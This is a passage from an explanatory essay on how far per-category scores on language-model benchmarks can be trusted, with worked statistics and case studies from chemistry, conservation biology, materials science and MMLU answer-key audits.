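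In analytical chemistry, even o1-preview correctly answered only 22% of the questions about the number of signals in an NMR spectrum. Comparing the models with chemists on these questions is somewhat unfair, because the chemists saw a drawing of each molecule while the models got a line of text that encodes its structure. Mirza and colleagues conclude that accuracy within a topic can vary widely with the type of question and the reasoning it needs.

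These weak spots would matter less if a model's stated confidence showed when it was likely to be wrong. The researchers asked several models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. For some models, the ratings had no meaningful relationship with whether the answers were right. On questions about the safety of compounds, GPT-4's confidence rating was 1 for the one it answered correctly and averaged 4 for the six it got wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were better overall, but on questions about hazard symbols they averaged 2.0 for correct answers and 1.83 for wrong ones. Seven questions are too few to say much about GPT-4's confidence ratings on safety in general. All of these models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher on most of the benchmark.

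### Sorting questions by subject and skill

One remedy for a taxonomy that misses failures on some kinds of task is to sort every question by kind of task as well as by subject. Li and colleagues labelled each question in STEMVerse with a sub-discipline and one of the six levels in Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify mental tasks. The levels are remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. GPT-4o assigned the labels, and master's and doctoral students checked 10% of them, with agreement scores between 0.87 and 0.92.

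The second label can reveal differences that a subject score hides. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Instruct scored 79% on questions that required applying a method and 54% on those that required analysing a problem. Difficulty probably explains part of the difference, because the mathematics questions range from school word problems to olympiad problems. The models tested were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

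The drawback is that each category contains fewer questions. Crossing 27 sub-disciplines with six levels gives 162 cells. An even spread would put about 126 questions in each cell, which would be plenty, but some sub-disciplines have very few questions even before they are divided by level. Every model's score in mathematical analysis, the branch that includes calculus, is 0%, 33.33% or 66.67%, which suggests that it has only three questions.

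One of the paper's main findings relies on this category. Li and colleagues report that training Qwen3-14B to follow instructions made it worse at specialised mathematics, and give as an example its score in analysis, which fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. If the category had three questions, that is a difference of one answer. Scores in the four larger named branches fell by between 1 and 7 points, so the finding may be right, but the effect is much smaller than the example suggests.

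They also report that accuracy on chemistry questions at the "understand" level jumps from about 60% to 90% between the versions of Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The scores are consistent with a set of 13 questions, of which the smaller instruction-trained model got 9 right and the larger one 12. If 13 questions were divided evenly among six branches of chemistry, each branch would have about two.

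A benchmark maker can limit this problem by scoring combinations of subject and skill only where there are enough questions, and otherwise reporting scores by subject and by skill separately. A laboratory with a narrow use can also write its own questions for the cells it needs. If it mainly wants help reading polymer spectra, it would learn far more from 60 questions on that task than from three questions in each of the 162 cells.

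## How large are the differences between categories in real tests?

The largest test of language models in conservation biology measures accuracy by task type and species group. Accuracy varies greatly between tasks, but the differences between species groups depend on the task.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) grades species by extinction risk on its Red List, and records where they live and what threatens them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, Uryu (2025) asked five models to reproduce this information for 21,955 species assessed in 2022 and 2023. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, all without web search. Uryu excluded models designed for extended reasoning.

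For every species, the models answered multiple-choice questions about its classification, from kingdom down to family. These questions came in two versions, one with wrong options from related groups and one with random wrong options. The models also had to name the species' Red List category, list the countries where it lives and pick its threats from 12 broad types.

| Task | Mean of five models | Best model |
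|---|---|---|
| Classification, related wrong options | 91.8% | GPT-4.1, 96.9% |
| Classification, random wrong options | 98.0% | GPT-4.1, 99.5% |
| Conservation status | 27.2% | GPT-4.1, 42.8% |
| Range | 45.6% | GPT-4.1, 53.4% |
| Threats | 46.4% | Claude Sonnet 4, 47.5% |

The average of the five rows is 61.8%. If classification counts once, at its mean of 94.9%, the average falls to 53.5%. The three conservation tasks alone average 39.7%, which is 22 points below the five-row average for the same models.

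Uryu gives GPT-4.1 an overall accuracy of 67.8%. That matches a five-row average if the model scored 46.4% on threats, so the overall figure appears to count classification twice. On the same assumption, GPT-4.1 averaged 47.5% on the three conservation tasks. The lower figure is more useful to someone assessing a species' risk of extinction, because they usually know its family already.

### What the status and threat scores measure

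The five models averaged 27.2% on conservation status. A program that always gave the most common category would score 32.2%, so the models fell below this baseline on average, although Uryu writes that they exceeded it. GPT-4.1 did exceed it, by about 11 points. Wrong answers tended to be close to the correct category, such as "Vulnerable" for a species listed as "Endangered".

Uryu attributes the difference between classification and status to a fundamental weakness in reasoning that all such models share. The test only weakly supports this. The models received a species' name but no data on its population or range, so the status question mainly tested recall of a published label. Some models may have given a label from before the latest assessment. The question formats also differed, since classification came with options to choose from while the range task required a complete list of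 countries.

Some evidence suggests that a model can apply the Red List's rules when given the necessary information. *Yes AI can pass the Red List Assessor Exam* (2025), an account of a personal project, reports that Anthropic's agent Claude Code passed eight out of eight exams for Red List assessors, averaging 86% against a pass mark of 75%. This was an informal test of a different skill, but it makes it less likely that the model is generally unable to reason about conservation status.

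The 46.4% for threats comes from a lenient rule that gives partial credit. Under this rule, 90.3% of the responses contained at least one correct threat. Only 0.2% matched the full list of threats exactly, and Uryu reports a precision of 4.2%, so about one in 24 of the threats the models named was correct. If 4.2% replaced 46.4%, the average of the three conservation tasks would fall from 39.7% to 25.7%.

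However, these figures are inconsistent. The models named 1.7 wrong threats per species on average. If nine in ten responses also contained a correct one, precision would have to be at least 30%. The appendix mentions a strict and a looser way of matching threat names, so the 90.3% and the 4.2% probably come from different rules. The strict rule may have rejected some correct answers because of their wording. The models' performance on threats is therefore uncertain, but the very low rate of exact matches suggests that people should check the models' lists before using them in an assessment.

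### How much the mix of species matters

Vertebrates and plants make up 93% of Uryu's sample. Among all the species that scientists have described, the proportions are very different:

| | Share of sample | Rough share of described species | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates | 48% | 3% | 95.6% |
| Plants | 45% | 17% | 95.1% |
| Invertebrates | 6% | 70% | 89.1% |
| Fungi | 1% | 9% | 87.5% |

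The shares of described species are approximate. They combine older counts of animals and plants from Citizendium's *Species (biology)/Catalogs* with a newer IUCN figure of about 155,000 named fungi. Such counts are not always up to date, according to Our World in Data's *Number of described species*.

On classification, even this degree of skew makes little difference. If each group were weighted by its share of described species, mean accuracy would be about 90% instead of 94.9%. No weighting of the four groups could lower the mean by more than about 7 points, because the weakest group scores 87.5%.

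That limit assumes the models would do as well on other species in each group as on those in the sample. According to NECCA's *IUCN Red List*, a page from Greece's environment agency, assessors have evaluated only about 7% of described species. The invertebrates they have assessed are probably better documented than most of the million or so others, so the models might do worse on the rest.

The mix of species matters much more on the other tasks. On range, the models scored 53.5% for vertebrates and 16.7% for fungi. A mycologist who relied on the average of 45.6% would expect almost three times the models' actual accuracy for fungi. On conservation status, the models scored 35% for vertebrates and 19.3% for plants. In both cases, they did relatively well on the largest group in the sample, which by the gap formula inflates the overall score.

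Uryu plausibly suggests that the models do badly on fungi because people have written less about them, but popularity doesn't explain all the differences. Models did much better on the status of mammals (50.8%) than of amphibians (33.5%), as one would expect if they had learned more about famous animals. But they did better on the range of amphibians (59.2%) than of mammals (51%), perhaps because many amphibians live in small, well-mapped areas. Among vertebrate classes, classification accuracy was highest for amphibians and lowest for birds. Within the vertebrates, only the status results clearly support the claim in the paper's summary that models favour charismatic vertebrates.

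### Small effect sizes and large differences in accuracy

Uryu also reports that species group has only a small statistical effect. After allowing for the task and the model, it explains 2.1% of the variation in accuracy. Another measure, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results, and researchers commonly call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Between vertebrates and the other groups, *d* is 0.27 for fungi, 0.20 for invertebrates and 0.02 for plants. (An appendix gives 4.11 for amphibians against invertebrates, but the published standard errors for classification imply a value below 1.)

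Small values like these can still reflect differences that matter to a user. Averaged over the tasks, the models scored 62.3% for vertebrates and 45.8% for fungi. If two equally large groups of questions had these accuracies and every answer were either right or wrong, the group a question belonged to would explain less than 3% of the variation, and *d* would be about 0.33. Both values are small because individual answers vary between completely right and completely wrong, but there would still be 16 or 17 more errors per hundred questions on fungi than on vertebrates.

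Averaging over tasks also hides where the differences are. Plants have a negligible *d* overall but a deficit of almost 16 points on conservation status.

### Newer tests in biology

Nobody seems to have repeated Uryu's study with 2026 models, so its accuracy figures may be badly out of date. *eco llm* (Dorm, Millard and colleagues, 2026) also found that models beat simple baselines but did poorly at giving accurate ranges and threats. It is newer than Uryu's study, but the models it tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, are older than most of Uryu's.

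*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests a related skill, identifying organisms in photographs. It includes 100,000 images and 890,000 questions about them. Chordates, the group that includes all vertebrates, make up half of the images. A model that always answered "Chordata" when asked for the phylum would beat three of the models tested, one of which scored 48.6%.

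The paper therefore also measures how far each model gets above the score from blind guessing. With accuracy *a* and guessing baseline *b*, both as fractions:

share of possible improvement = (*a* − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*)

The models achieved 45% of the possible improvement for phylum and 49% for class, the next level down. Their raw accuracy was higher for phylum mainly because phylum is easier to guess. On Uryu's status question, GPT-4.1 achieved only 16% of the possible improvement over always choosing the most common category, calculated with the same formula.

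Raw accuracy in the image test fell at every step from phylum to species. Uryu's classification questions stopped at family, so the 94.9% score is weak evidence that a model can tell apart species in the same genus.

### Nineteen subfields of materials science

*OmniMatBench* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 3,171 questions in 19 subfields of materials science. The models had to interpret figures and tables as well as text. For open-ended questions, an automatic marker checked how many of the experts' key points an answer covered and how much of the answer was correct and relevant. For calculations, each number, unit or formula had to match the answer key. A model's overall score, from 0 to 1, is the average of its scores on the two kinds of question.

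Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 0.372. Its subfield scores ranged from 0.211 to 0.557, a much wider spread than the species groups had on classification. The same subfield was the weakest for 12 of the 13 models, so choosing another model would not have avoided the problem.

Models generally did better in metallic materials, materials chemistry and welding than in metallurgical engineering, electronic materials, nanomaterials and the moulding of composites. Liu and colleagues conclude that models handle common concepts better than specialised engineering that depends on knowledge of particular processes. One of their examples is a question about a machine that melts plastic with two rotating screws and then injects it into a mould. The model described twin-screw extrusion in general and missed the injection step.

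The pattern has exceptions, such as welding, which is also specialised engineering. Missing formulas explain only part of the weakness. On a sample of 458 questions, providing the correct formulas and solution plan raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 25.5% to 35.6% and GPT-5.5's from 23.4% to 28.0%. Most of the remaining errors must have come from reading the figure, choosing the values or carrying out the calculation.

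Strict marking keeps all the scores low. Two doctoral students in materials science scored 0.311 on a sample of the questions without using software. Some subfield scores are imprecise. For example, only 11 of the 98 nanomaterials questions are open-ended, and those 11 determine half of the category's score.

Although scores differ widely between subfields, the benchmark's mix of questions does not inflate the overall score. The 19 subfields are fairly even in size, with 98 to 231 questions each, and the equal-weight average of Claude Opus 4.7's subfield scores is 0.372, the same as its overall score. But for an engineer who works only in the weakest subfield, the relevant score is 16 points lower.

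### Current models on research problems in materials

For evidence on newer models, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierMat*, wrote 330 multiple-choice problems based on research in universities and industry. Most ask a model to infer an experimental result that the problem withholds. The researchers sorted the problems by the property under study, with a separate category for trade-offs between properties. These are the scores of three of the models, with equal-weight averages calculated from them:

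| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 53.9% | 46.6% | 48.5% |
| Thermal | 50.7% | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Trade-offs | 44.6% | 36.4% | 32.2% |
| Protective | 61.1% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| Electromagnetic | 65.2% | 52.2% | 58.7% |
| Electrical | 58.5% | 57.7% | 53.8% |
| **All problems** | 53.7% | 47.3% | 47.6% |
| **Equal-weight average** | 55.7% | 49.1% | 49.4% |

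Mechanical problems make up 40% of the benchmark, but none of these models is especially strong on them, so the category's large share slightly lowers the overall scores. Weighting the six categories equally raises the scores by about 2 points.

All seven models tested scored lowest on trade-offs. The 21-point range in GPT-6 Astra's category scores is uncertain, however, because the published percentages imply that the electromagnetic category has only 23 problems. With so few, the 95% margin of error on the model's score in that category is about 20 points either way.

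The electrical category shows how the type of question can distort a comparison between subjects. Electrical problems seemed easy in FrontierMat's full results because of their format and source. Some problems in FrontierMat have one correct option and others have several. On the latter, a model gets half a point if it finds only some of the correct options, and nothing if it includes a wrong one. To make a fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues looked only at 202 problems with several correct options that came from the same construction process. Five general-purpose models averaged 19.4% on the electrical problems in this set, their lowest average in any category.

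A laboratory that develops conductive composites could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the full table. Chen and colleagues also warn that their benchmark covers the field unevenly, with too many problems on composites.

### A synthesis benchmark with small differences

Differences were much smaller in MatterMech, a benchmark about how researchers make nanomaterials. In *Mechanisms of Matter*, Pu, Lin and Chen (2025) used a language model to write multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of published papers, and a group of AI agents to revise them. A model then turned each question into a fill-in-the-blank version. The benchmark has 300 questions in each format for each of eight subfields, including polymers, ceramics and semiconductors.

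Averaged over 14 models, multiple-choice accuracy ranged from 49% for semiconductors to 58% for polymers. Fill-in-the-blank accuracy ranged from 22% to 27%. Accuracy differed more between formats than between subfields. Qwen-Max, the best model on multiple choice, scored 62% in that format and 35% on fill-in-the-blank.

Because the subfields have equal numbers of questions and similar scores, no reweighting could lower the multiple-choice average of 54% by more than about 5 points. This is good evidence that a model's overall score can fairly summarize a benchmark's categories, but weaker evidence that the models know the eight subfields equally well. All the questions came from abstracts through the same process, and many may depend more on general scientific reasoning than on knowledge of a particular material. The abstracts came from papers with more than 25 citations, so obscure topics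 were less likely to appear. The 14 models are also old and mostly small.

### When the differences are large

The table compares the effect of equal weights in these studies. For the tasks in the Red List study, "overall" means the average over all answers, which gives the threats task slightly less weight because Uryu skipped species without threat data.

| | Category scores | Overall | Equal-weight average |
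|---|---|---|---|
| Red List, four tasks | 27–95% | 63% | 54% |
| Red List classification, four species groups | 88–96% | 95% | 92% |
| OmniMatBench, 19 subfields (Claude Opus 4.7) | 21–56% | 37% | 37% |
| FrontierMat, six categories (GPT-6 Astra) | 45–65% | 54% | 56% |
| MatterMech multiple choice, eight subfields | 49–58% | 54% | 54% |

Accuracy differed most between categories with different kinds of tasks, such as listing countries and choosing a family from a few options. Part of that difference comes from the tasks' difficulty and scoring, so it doesn't measure knowledge alone. But a user who needs a list of countries will still get less accurate answers.

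Differences between subjects were small when the questions had the same format and a model could answer many of them from general patterns. Classification questions are probably like this, because the scientific name of an unfamiliar fungus often gives a clue to its relatives. The name is much less useful for working out which countries the fungus lives in, and the models did far worse on that question for fungi than for vertebrates. The specialised engineering questions in OmniMatBench also often depend on details of one process or device.

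The size of the differences may also depend on how closely related the categories are. MatterMech's subfields all concern the synthesis of nanomaterials, while OmniMatBench's categories range from gemstones to welding. These few studies can't separate that explanation from the others, because the studies also differ in which models they tested, who wrote the questions and how the answers were marked.

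## How far can a breakdown by category be trusted?

A breakdown by category can show where a model is weak, even when its overall score is high. Readers can also use the breakdown to see how much the overall score depends on the benchmark's mix of questions, and to recalculate the score using their own mix.

MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, is a clear but dated example. In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs* (2024), Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the benchmark's seven topics. When they showed the model worked examples of the skill each problem needed, it solved 54% of the problems overall, 74% in pre-algebra and 27% in intermediate algebra. Weighting the topics equally gives an average of 51%, so the benchmark's mix of topics raises the overall score by less than 3 points, even though scores on individual topics differ by as much as 47. A user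 with equal numbers of intermediate algebra and precalculus problems would have got right answers to only about 30% of them.

The topics ranked in the same order when Didolkar and colleagues chose the worked examples in two other ways, so the weak topics were not specific to one prompt. These figures don't show how current models perform, though. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) notes that the best scores on MATH had already passed 90%.

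*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and 73% of the wrong answers concerned visual perception. That share of errors doesn't show that the models are worse at visual prompts, because it also depends on how many of the prompts were visual. If 73% were, the models would be as accurate on them as on the rest. However, extra reasoning helped much less on visual prompts than on text, which suggests a real weakness in visual perception.

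### How many questions does a category need?

Suppose a model gets 17 of GPQA Diamond's 19 biology questions right, or 89%. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives a range of 76% to 103%, which can't be right. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With *p* for the fraction correct, *n* for the number of questions and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

centre = (*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

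margin = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

For a score of 17 out of 19, the interval is centred on 83% with a margin of 14 points, so it runs from about 69% to 97%. This score is plausible both for a model that gets almost a third of such questions wrong and for one that is nearly always right.

Even 19 out of 19 supports only "at least 85%" at 95% one-sided confidence, by the formula for perfect scores used earlier for a category of three questions. Turning that formula around gives the number of correct answers in a row that a model needs to show that its error rate is below *e*:

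answers needed = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *e*)

This gives 59 correct answers in a row for an error rate of 5%, and 299 for 1%. If the model makes one mistake, showing an error rate below 5% takes 93 questions instead of 59. Even a model that is right 99% of the time can easily fail the test by bad luck, since it has only a 55% chance of getting 59 in a row.

| Questions in the category | 95% interval if 90% are right | Lowest compatible accuracy if all are right |
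|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70–97% | 86% |
| 50 | 79–96% | 94% |
| 100 | 83–94% | 97% |
| 400 | 87–93% | 99% |

If there are no errors in *n* questions, the error rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and it works because ln 0.05 is close to −3. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) applies it to an answer key. A check found no answers that contradicted their source, which gave an upper limit of 0.2% on the error rate. However, the source sentence didn't fully settle 12.1% of the answers, so the limit covers only outright contradictions.

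Small categories also make it hard to compare subjects. The best GPQA Diamond score that Vals AI listed on September 1, 2026 was 95.45%, which means nine wrong answers across three subjects. If those nine were spread at random over the questions, two or more would be in biology about 21% of the time. Two wrong answers in biology would put the model at 89% there and 96% in the other two subjects combined, so that gap isn't good evidence that the model is weaker in biology.

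### The lowest of many categories

People reading a breakdown usually look first at the lowest score, which tends to understate the model's accuracy in that category. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of 20 categories, and each category has 25 questions. Its scores will vary by chance, and the lowest will average about 64%. On 25 new questions from that category, the model would average 80%.

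Testing each category for statistical significance can still produce false alarms. The test gives a *p*-value, the chance of a score at least this low if the model were really no weaker in that category than in the rest. If a tester flags every category with a *p*-value below 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm among 20 independent categories can be as high as 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

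The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of categories. With 20 categories, the limit becomes 0.0025. In this example, the tester would then flag a category only if the model got 13 or fewer right out of 25, instead of 16 or fewer. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses more real weaknesses. If the model's true accuracy in one category were 60%, the tester would flag that category only 27% of the time, down from 73% without the correction.

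The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The tester sorts the *m* categories from the smallest *p*-value to the largest and finds the last one whose *p*-value is no more than 0.05 × *k* ÷ *m*, where *k* is the category's position in the list. The tester then flags that category and all those before it. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of flags are false. The procedure suits a laboratory that plans to check each flagged category and can tolerate an occasional false positive.

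### Partial pooling

Another approach is to adjust the scores themselves. A *hierarchical model* treats the categories as related and draws each category's score towards the average, most strongly where there are few questions. Statisticians call this partial pooling. In a simple version, *s* is the standard deviation of the true accuracies across categories, and *c* is the standard error of one category's score:

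weight = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *c*²)

pooled estimate = weight × category's own score + (1 − weight) × average of all categories

In the example where the model is equally strong in all 20 categories, *s* is zero, so every estimate becomes 80%, the correct value. With real data, an analyst has to estimate *s* from the scores by checking how much more they vary than chance would explain.

The same adjustment can hide a weak category. Suppose a model averages 80%, its true accuracy in a category typically differs from that average by 5 points, and it answers four of ten questions on glasses correctly. The standard error for ten questions is about 13 points, so the category's own score gets a weight of only 0.14, and the pooled estimate is 75%. If the model's true accuracy on glasses is 40%, that estimate would badly mislead a glass chemist. If the model had instead answered 40 of 100 questions correctly,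 the estimate would be 56%, which is still too high but a clear warning.

Pooling treats glasses as a typical category, but a chemist may have good reason to think they aren't. It would be safer to pool glasses only with similar subjects, such as ceramics, and to publish the raw count next to the pooled estimate. Other models' results on the same test, if available, can also show whether the category is unusually hard.

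In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) apply a form of pooling to 114 models' answers to about 21,000 questions in 32 subsets. They estimate each model's ability in each subset, pulling the estimate towards that model's overall ability. They set the strength of this pull themselves instead of estimating it from the data. Reward models, which developers train to score other models' answers, were relatively better at judging which response people prefer than at factual questions. The differences were modest, typically 0.2 to 0.5 on a scale where overall abilities have a standard deviation of 1.

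### Errors in the answer key

All these calculations assume that the answer key is right. When the key's errors cluster in one subject, a model that knows the subject can look weak there because its correct answers are marked wrong.

For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions have a fault, such as a wrong answer key, an unclear question or more than one right answer. But 57 of the 100 virology questions were faulty, as were 25 in college chemistry, one in high school chemistry and none in college physics. Many of the faults probably arose when someone copied the questions from their original source. In college chemistry, for example, part of a long question sometimes became the first answer option.

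In virology, 33 of the 100 answer keys were wrong. A model that knew both virology and college physics perfectly could score 100% in physics but no more than about 67% in virology, so the breakdown would show a 33-point weakness that didn't exist.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% in virology on the original questions, which put it 16th. On the sound questions alone, it scored 93% and tied for first. This is good evidence that virology was not a weak subject for the model, but it doesn't establish a new ranking, because only 43 questions were sound and the ten models that Gema and colleagues compared all got between 37 and 40 of them right. In college chemistry, the model's score rose only from 60% to 76%, so part of its apparent weakness there was real.

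These models are old, but people still use MMLU and find errors in it. On December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a study of 5,406 MMLU questions, using four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 models gave the same answer on 69 questions where that answer differed from the key. The researchers could settle 63 of these disputes. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61.

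The earlier expert review had already caught 34 of the 63 errors, and the other 29 were new. Unanimous disagreement was an excellent sign of a bad key, but it caught only 34 of the 85 bad keys that the expert review had corrected, or 40%. If it also catches 40% of the errors in questions the experts never checked, more than 40 wrong keys remain in those questions.

Agreement among models might be less trustworthy in harder subjects, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models were both wrong on a benchmark of questions about images, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. Unrelated errors would have matched in only 26–27% of cases. On 134 questions, models agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key, and the paper therefore treats these questions only as candidates for review.

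Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much such overlap matters when language models act as judges. The errors of their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

equivalent number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

By this measure, ten judges count as about 3.5 independent ones. If Yue and Vance's 12 models had the same correlation, they would count as fewer than four. A unanimous vote is probably weakest as evidence in subjects where the models share a misconception, and users most need a correct answer key in those subjects.

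Land and Bikel look for wrong keys without requiring unanimity. For each question, they fit two curves to the models' answers. In one, the chance of matching the key rises towards certainty for very able models, and in the other it falls to zero. If the second curve fits better, they treat the key as suspect. Of the 200 most suspect questions, 95% had wrong keys, judging mainly by a consensus of strong models that GPT-5.4 compiled. Land and Bikel assumed that GPQA Diamond's key was correct, so their study provides no evidence about its accuracy.

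The error rate also depends on who checks. For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers' figure for biology, chemistry and health was about 18%, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research group FutureHouse put the share of wrong or misleading answers in biology and chemistry at about 29%. The kind of fault differs by subject too, so a reader can't correct the breakdown by subtracting one error rate from every subject's score. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a later review of the same benchmark, found that the faulty explanations in mathematics, biology and chemistry were mostly plain mistakes, while in engineering and the humanities the reviewers mostly could not decide.

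Faulty answer keys also don't explain every remaining error. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up samples from 15 older benchmarks on which models had almost stopped improving. They removed 86 of 250 questions from HotpotQA, a reading test, but only 2 of 270 from MMLU's high school mathematics. In most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or keys explained more than half of the models' apparent failures.

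The rest were real failures, including some on very easy questions. When a question asked for the second of two events, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. People had been ignoring such failures because they assumed that the last few errors on an old benchmark came from mistakes in the answer key. The models date from early 2025, so newer ones may not fail in these ways. The cleaned-up benchmarks may still contain some faults, since the researchers checked only questions that at least one model got wrong.

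### Leaked questions

Benchmark questions often end up in a model's training text, and the model may then repeat an answer it has seen instead of working it out. If a fraction *L* of a category's questions have leaked, the model gets all of those right, and its accuracy on unfamiliar questions is *a*:

category score = *L* + (1 − *L*) × *a*

A model that correctly answers 60% of unfamiliar questions and all leaked ones would score 80% in a category where half the questions had leaked, and 60% in a category of newly written questions. It would appear 20 points better in the first subject even if it were equally good at both. Leakage probably does differ between subjects, because some questions come from public websites and others from experts who wrote them for the test.

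One sign of leakage is a model that agrees with a wrong answer key. In most of MMLU's worst-affected subjects, models scored lower on the faulty questions than on the sound ones, as expected. In professional law and formal logic, they did about as well or better on the faulty ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised these questions. But most of the faulty questions in these two subjects had more than one right answer, so a model could also match the key without having seen it. The samples were also small, with 18 faulty questions in law and 13 in logic.

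Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the answer keys they had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. This happened on benchmarks of people's preferences but not on factual questions. The model may have been trained on the preference benchmarks' questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them, but its answers alone can't show which.

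*None of the Others* (2025) takes a more direct approach. It replaces the correct option with a statement that none of the other answers is correct, so a memorised answer no longer helps. It then compares results on the original and altered questions in each MMLU subject. A large drop in one subject suggests memorisation there, but it could also mean that the subject's wrong options are hard to rule out, which would make the altered questions harder.

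### Building categories from the questions

A breakdown can also be misleading because its categories don't match the model's weaknesses. Topic labels usually give only a coarse picture, as Bohacek and colleagues point out. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EVALTREE*, build a tree of categories from the benchmark's own questions instead. Their method, EvalTree, has four steps:

1. A language model reads each question and describes the capability it tests, without mentioning the question's specific content.
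2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar lists.
3. A program sorts the questions into groups with similar descriptions, then divides each group again, and so on down to single questions. At each stage it tries different numbers of groups and keeps the number that separates them most clearly.
4. A language model names every group by summarising the descriptions of the smaller groups inside it, working from the bottom of the tree to the top.

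EvalTree then searches the tree from the top for groups where the model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold *t*, which the user chooses. It uses a binomial test. If the true accuracy in a group of *n* questions were exactly *t*, the chance of *k* or fewer correct answers would be:

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *t*^*i* × (1 − *t*)^(*n* − *i*), for *i* from 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* questions out of *n*. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the model gets 40% of a group's questions right. With 12 correct out of 30, *P* is about 2%, so the group is significantly weak at the 5% level. With 8 correct out of 20, *P* is about 6%, so the group is not significantly weak at that level.

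A group counts as a weakness only if it and all its larger subgroups are significantly below the threshold. Otherwise the search moves down the tree. This stops the method from reporting "algebra" as a weakness when the model is bad only at abstract algebra. In the tree for MATH, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems about combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

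Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two other automatic methods. TextDiff shows a language model some questions that the tested model failed and some that it passed, and asks what distinguishes them. QualEval sorts the questions into a single layer of categories, such as 20 of them, and reports the lowest-scoring ones. EvalTree did best in three tests:

- On new questions from MATH and from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, the tested models did worse in the areas EvalTree had flagged than in those the other methods had flagged.
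- The researchers made up results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses. EvalTree usually matched those weaknesses better than either rival did at its best.
- They trained small models on extra examples aimed at the weaknesses each method had found. On MATH, EvalTree's choices raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as examples of mathematics in general.

It also used far fewer calls to language models, and finding 20 weaknesses on MATH cost about a twentieth as much as with TextDiff and about an eighth as much as with QualEval.

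EvalTree's results are encouraging, but they come mainly from mathematics, conversation and programming, so a chemist can't assume that its tree would divide chemistry usefully. EvalTree also needs a large benchmark. The 198 questions in GPQA Diamond would leave few groups big enough to test. Because EvalTree builds its categories from existing questions, it can't show that a benchmark has no questions on a topic such as glasses.

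Even when a weakness is statistically solid, it may come from how the replies were scored. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies, EvalTree found a group of requests on which GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

### Why a weakness needs fresh questions

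EvalTree tests many groups but doesn't correct for multiple comparisons. Zeng and colleagues leave users to account for this when they choose a threshold. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but doesn't show how many remain. The groups EvalTree reports also scored lowest on this particular set of questions, so their low scores are likely to be partly due to bad luck.

For this reason, the researchers kept some questions aside, placed them in the finished tree and checked accuracy on them. In the flagged groups, it was generally below the threshold, as it should be. They also tested whether weaknesses found on MATH also appeared in a separate set of college mathematics problems, with similar results.

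A laboratory can do the same with any breakdown. Suppose the invented model with 20 categories really is weaker in polymers, with an accuracy of 60% instead of 80%. A test of all 20 categories with the Bonferroni correction would detect this only 27% of the time. If the polymer score looks low but isn't significant in that test, the laboratory can write 60 new polymer questions and test that category alone at the ordinary 5% level. It would then detect the weakness about 96% of the time.

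Setting aside part of the original benchmark takes less work than writing new questions, but it guards only against chance results. The questions set aside share the benchmark's leaks into training data and probably its answer-key errors. New questions avoid the leaks as long as the laboratory keeps them private, and experts who check the answers as they write can avoid most of the errors.

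## When do category scores justify relying on a model?

Even when a model's category scores are trustworthy, a laboratory has to decide which requests to let the model answer. That decision depends on what its staff ask, how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether anyone will check the answers, none of which a benchmark measures.

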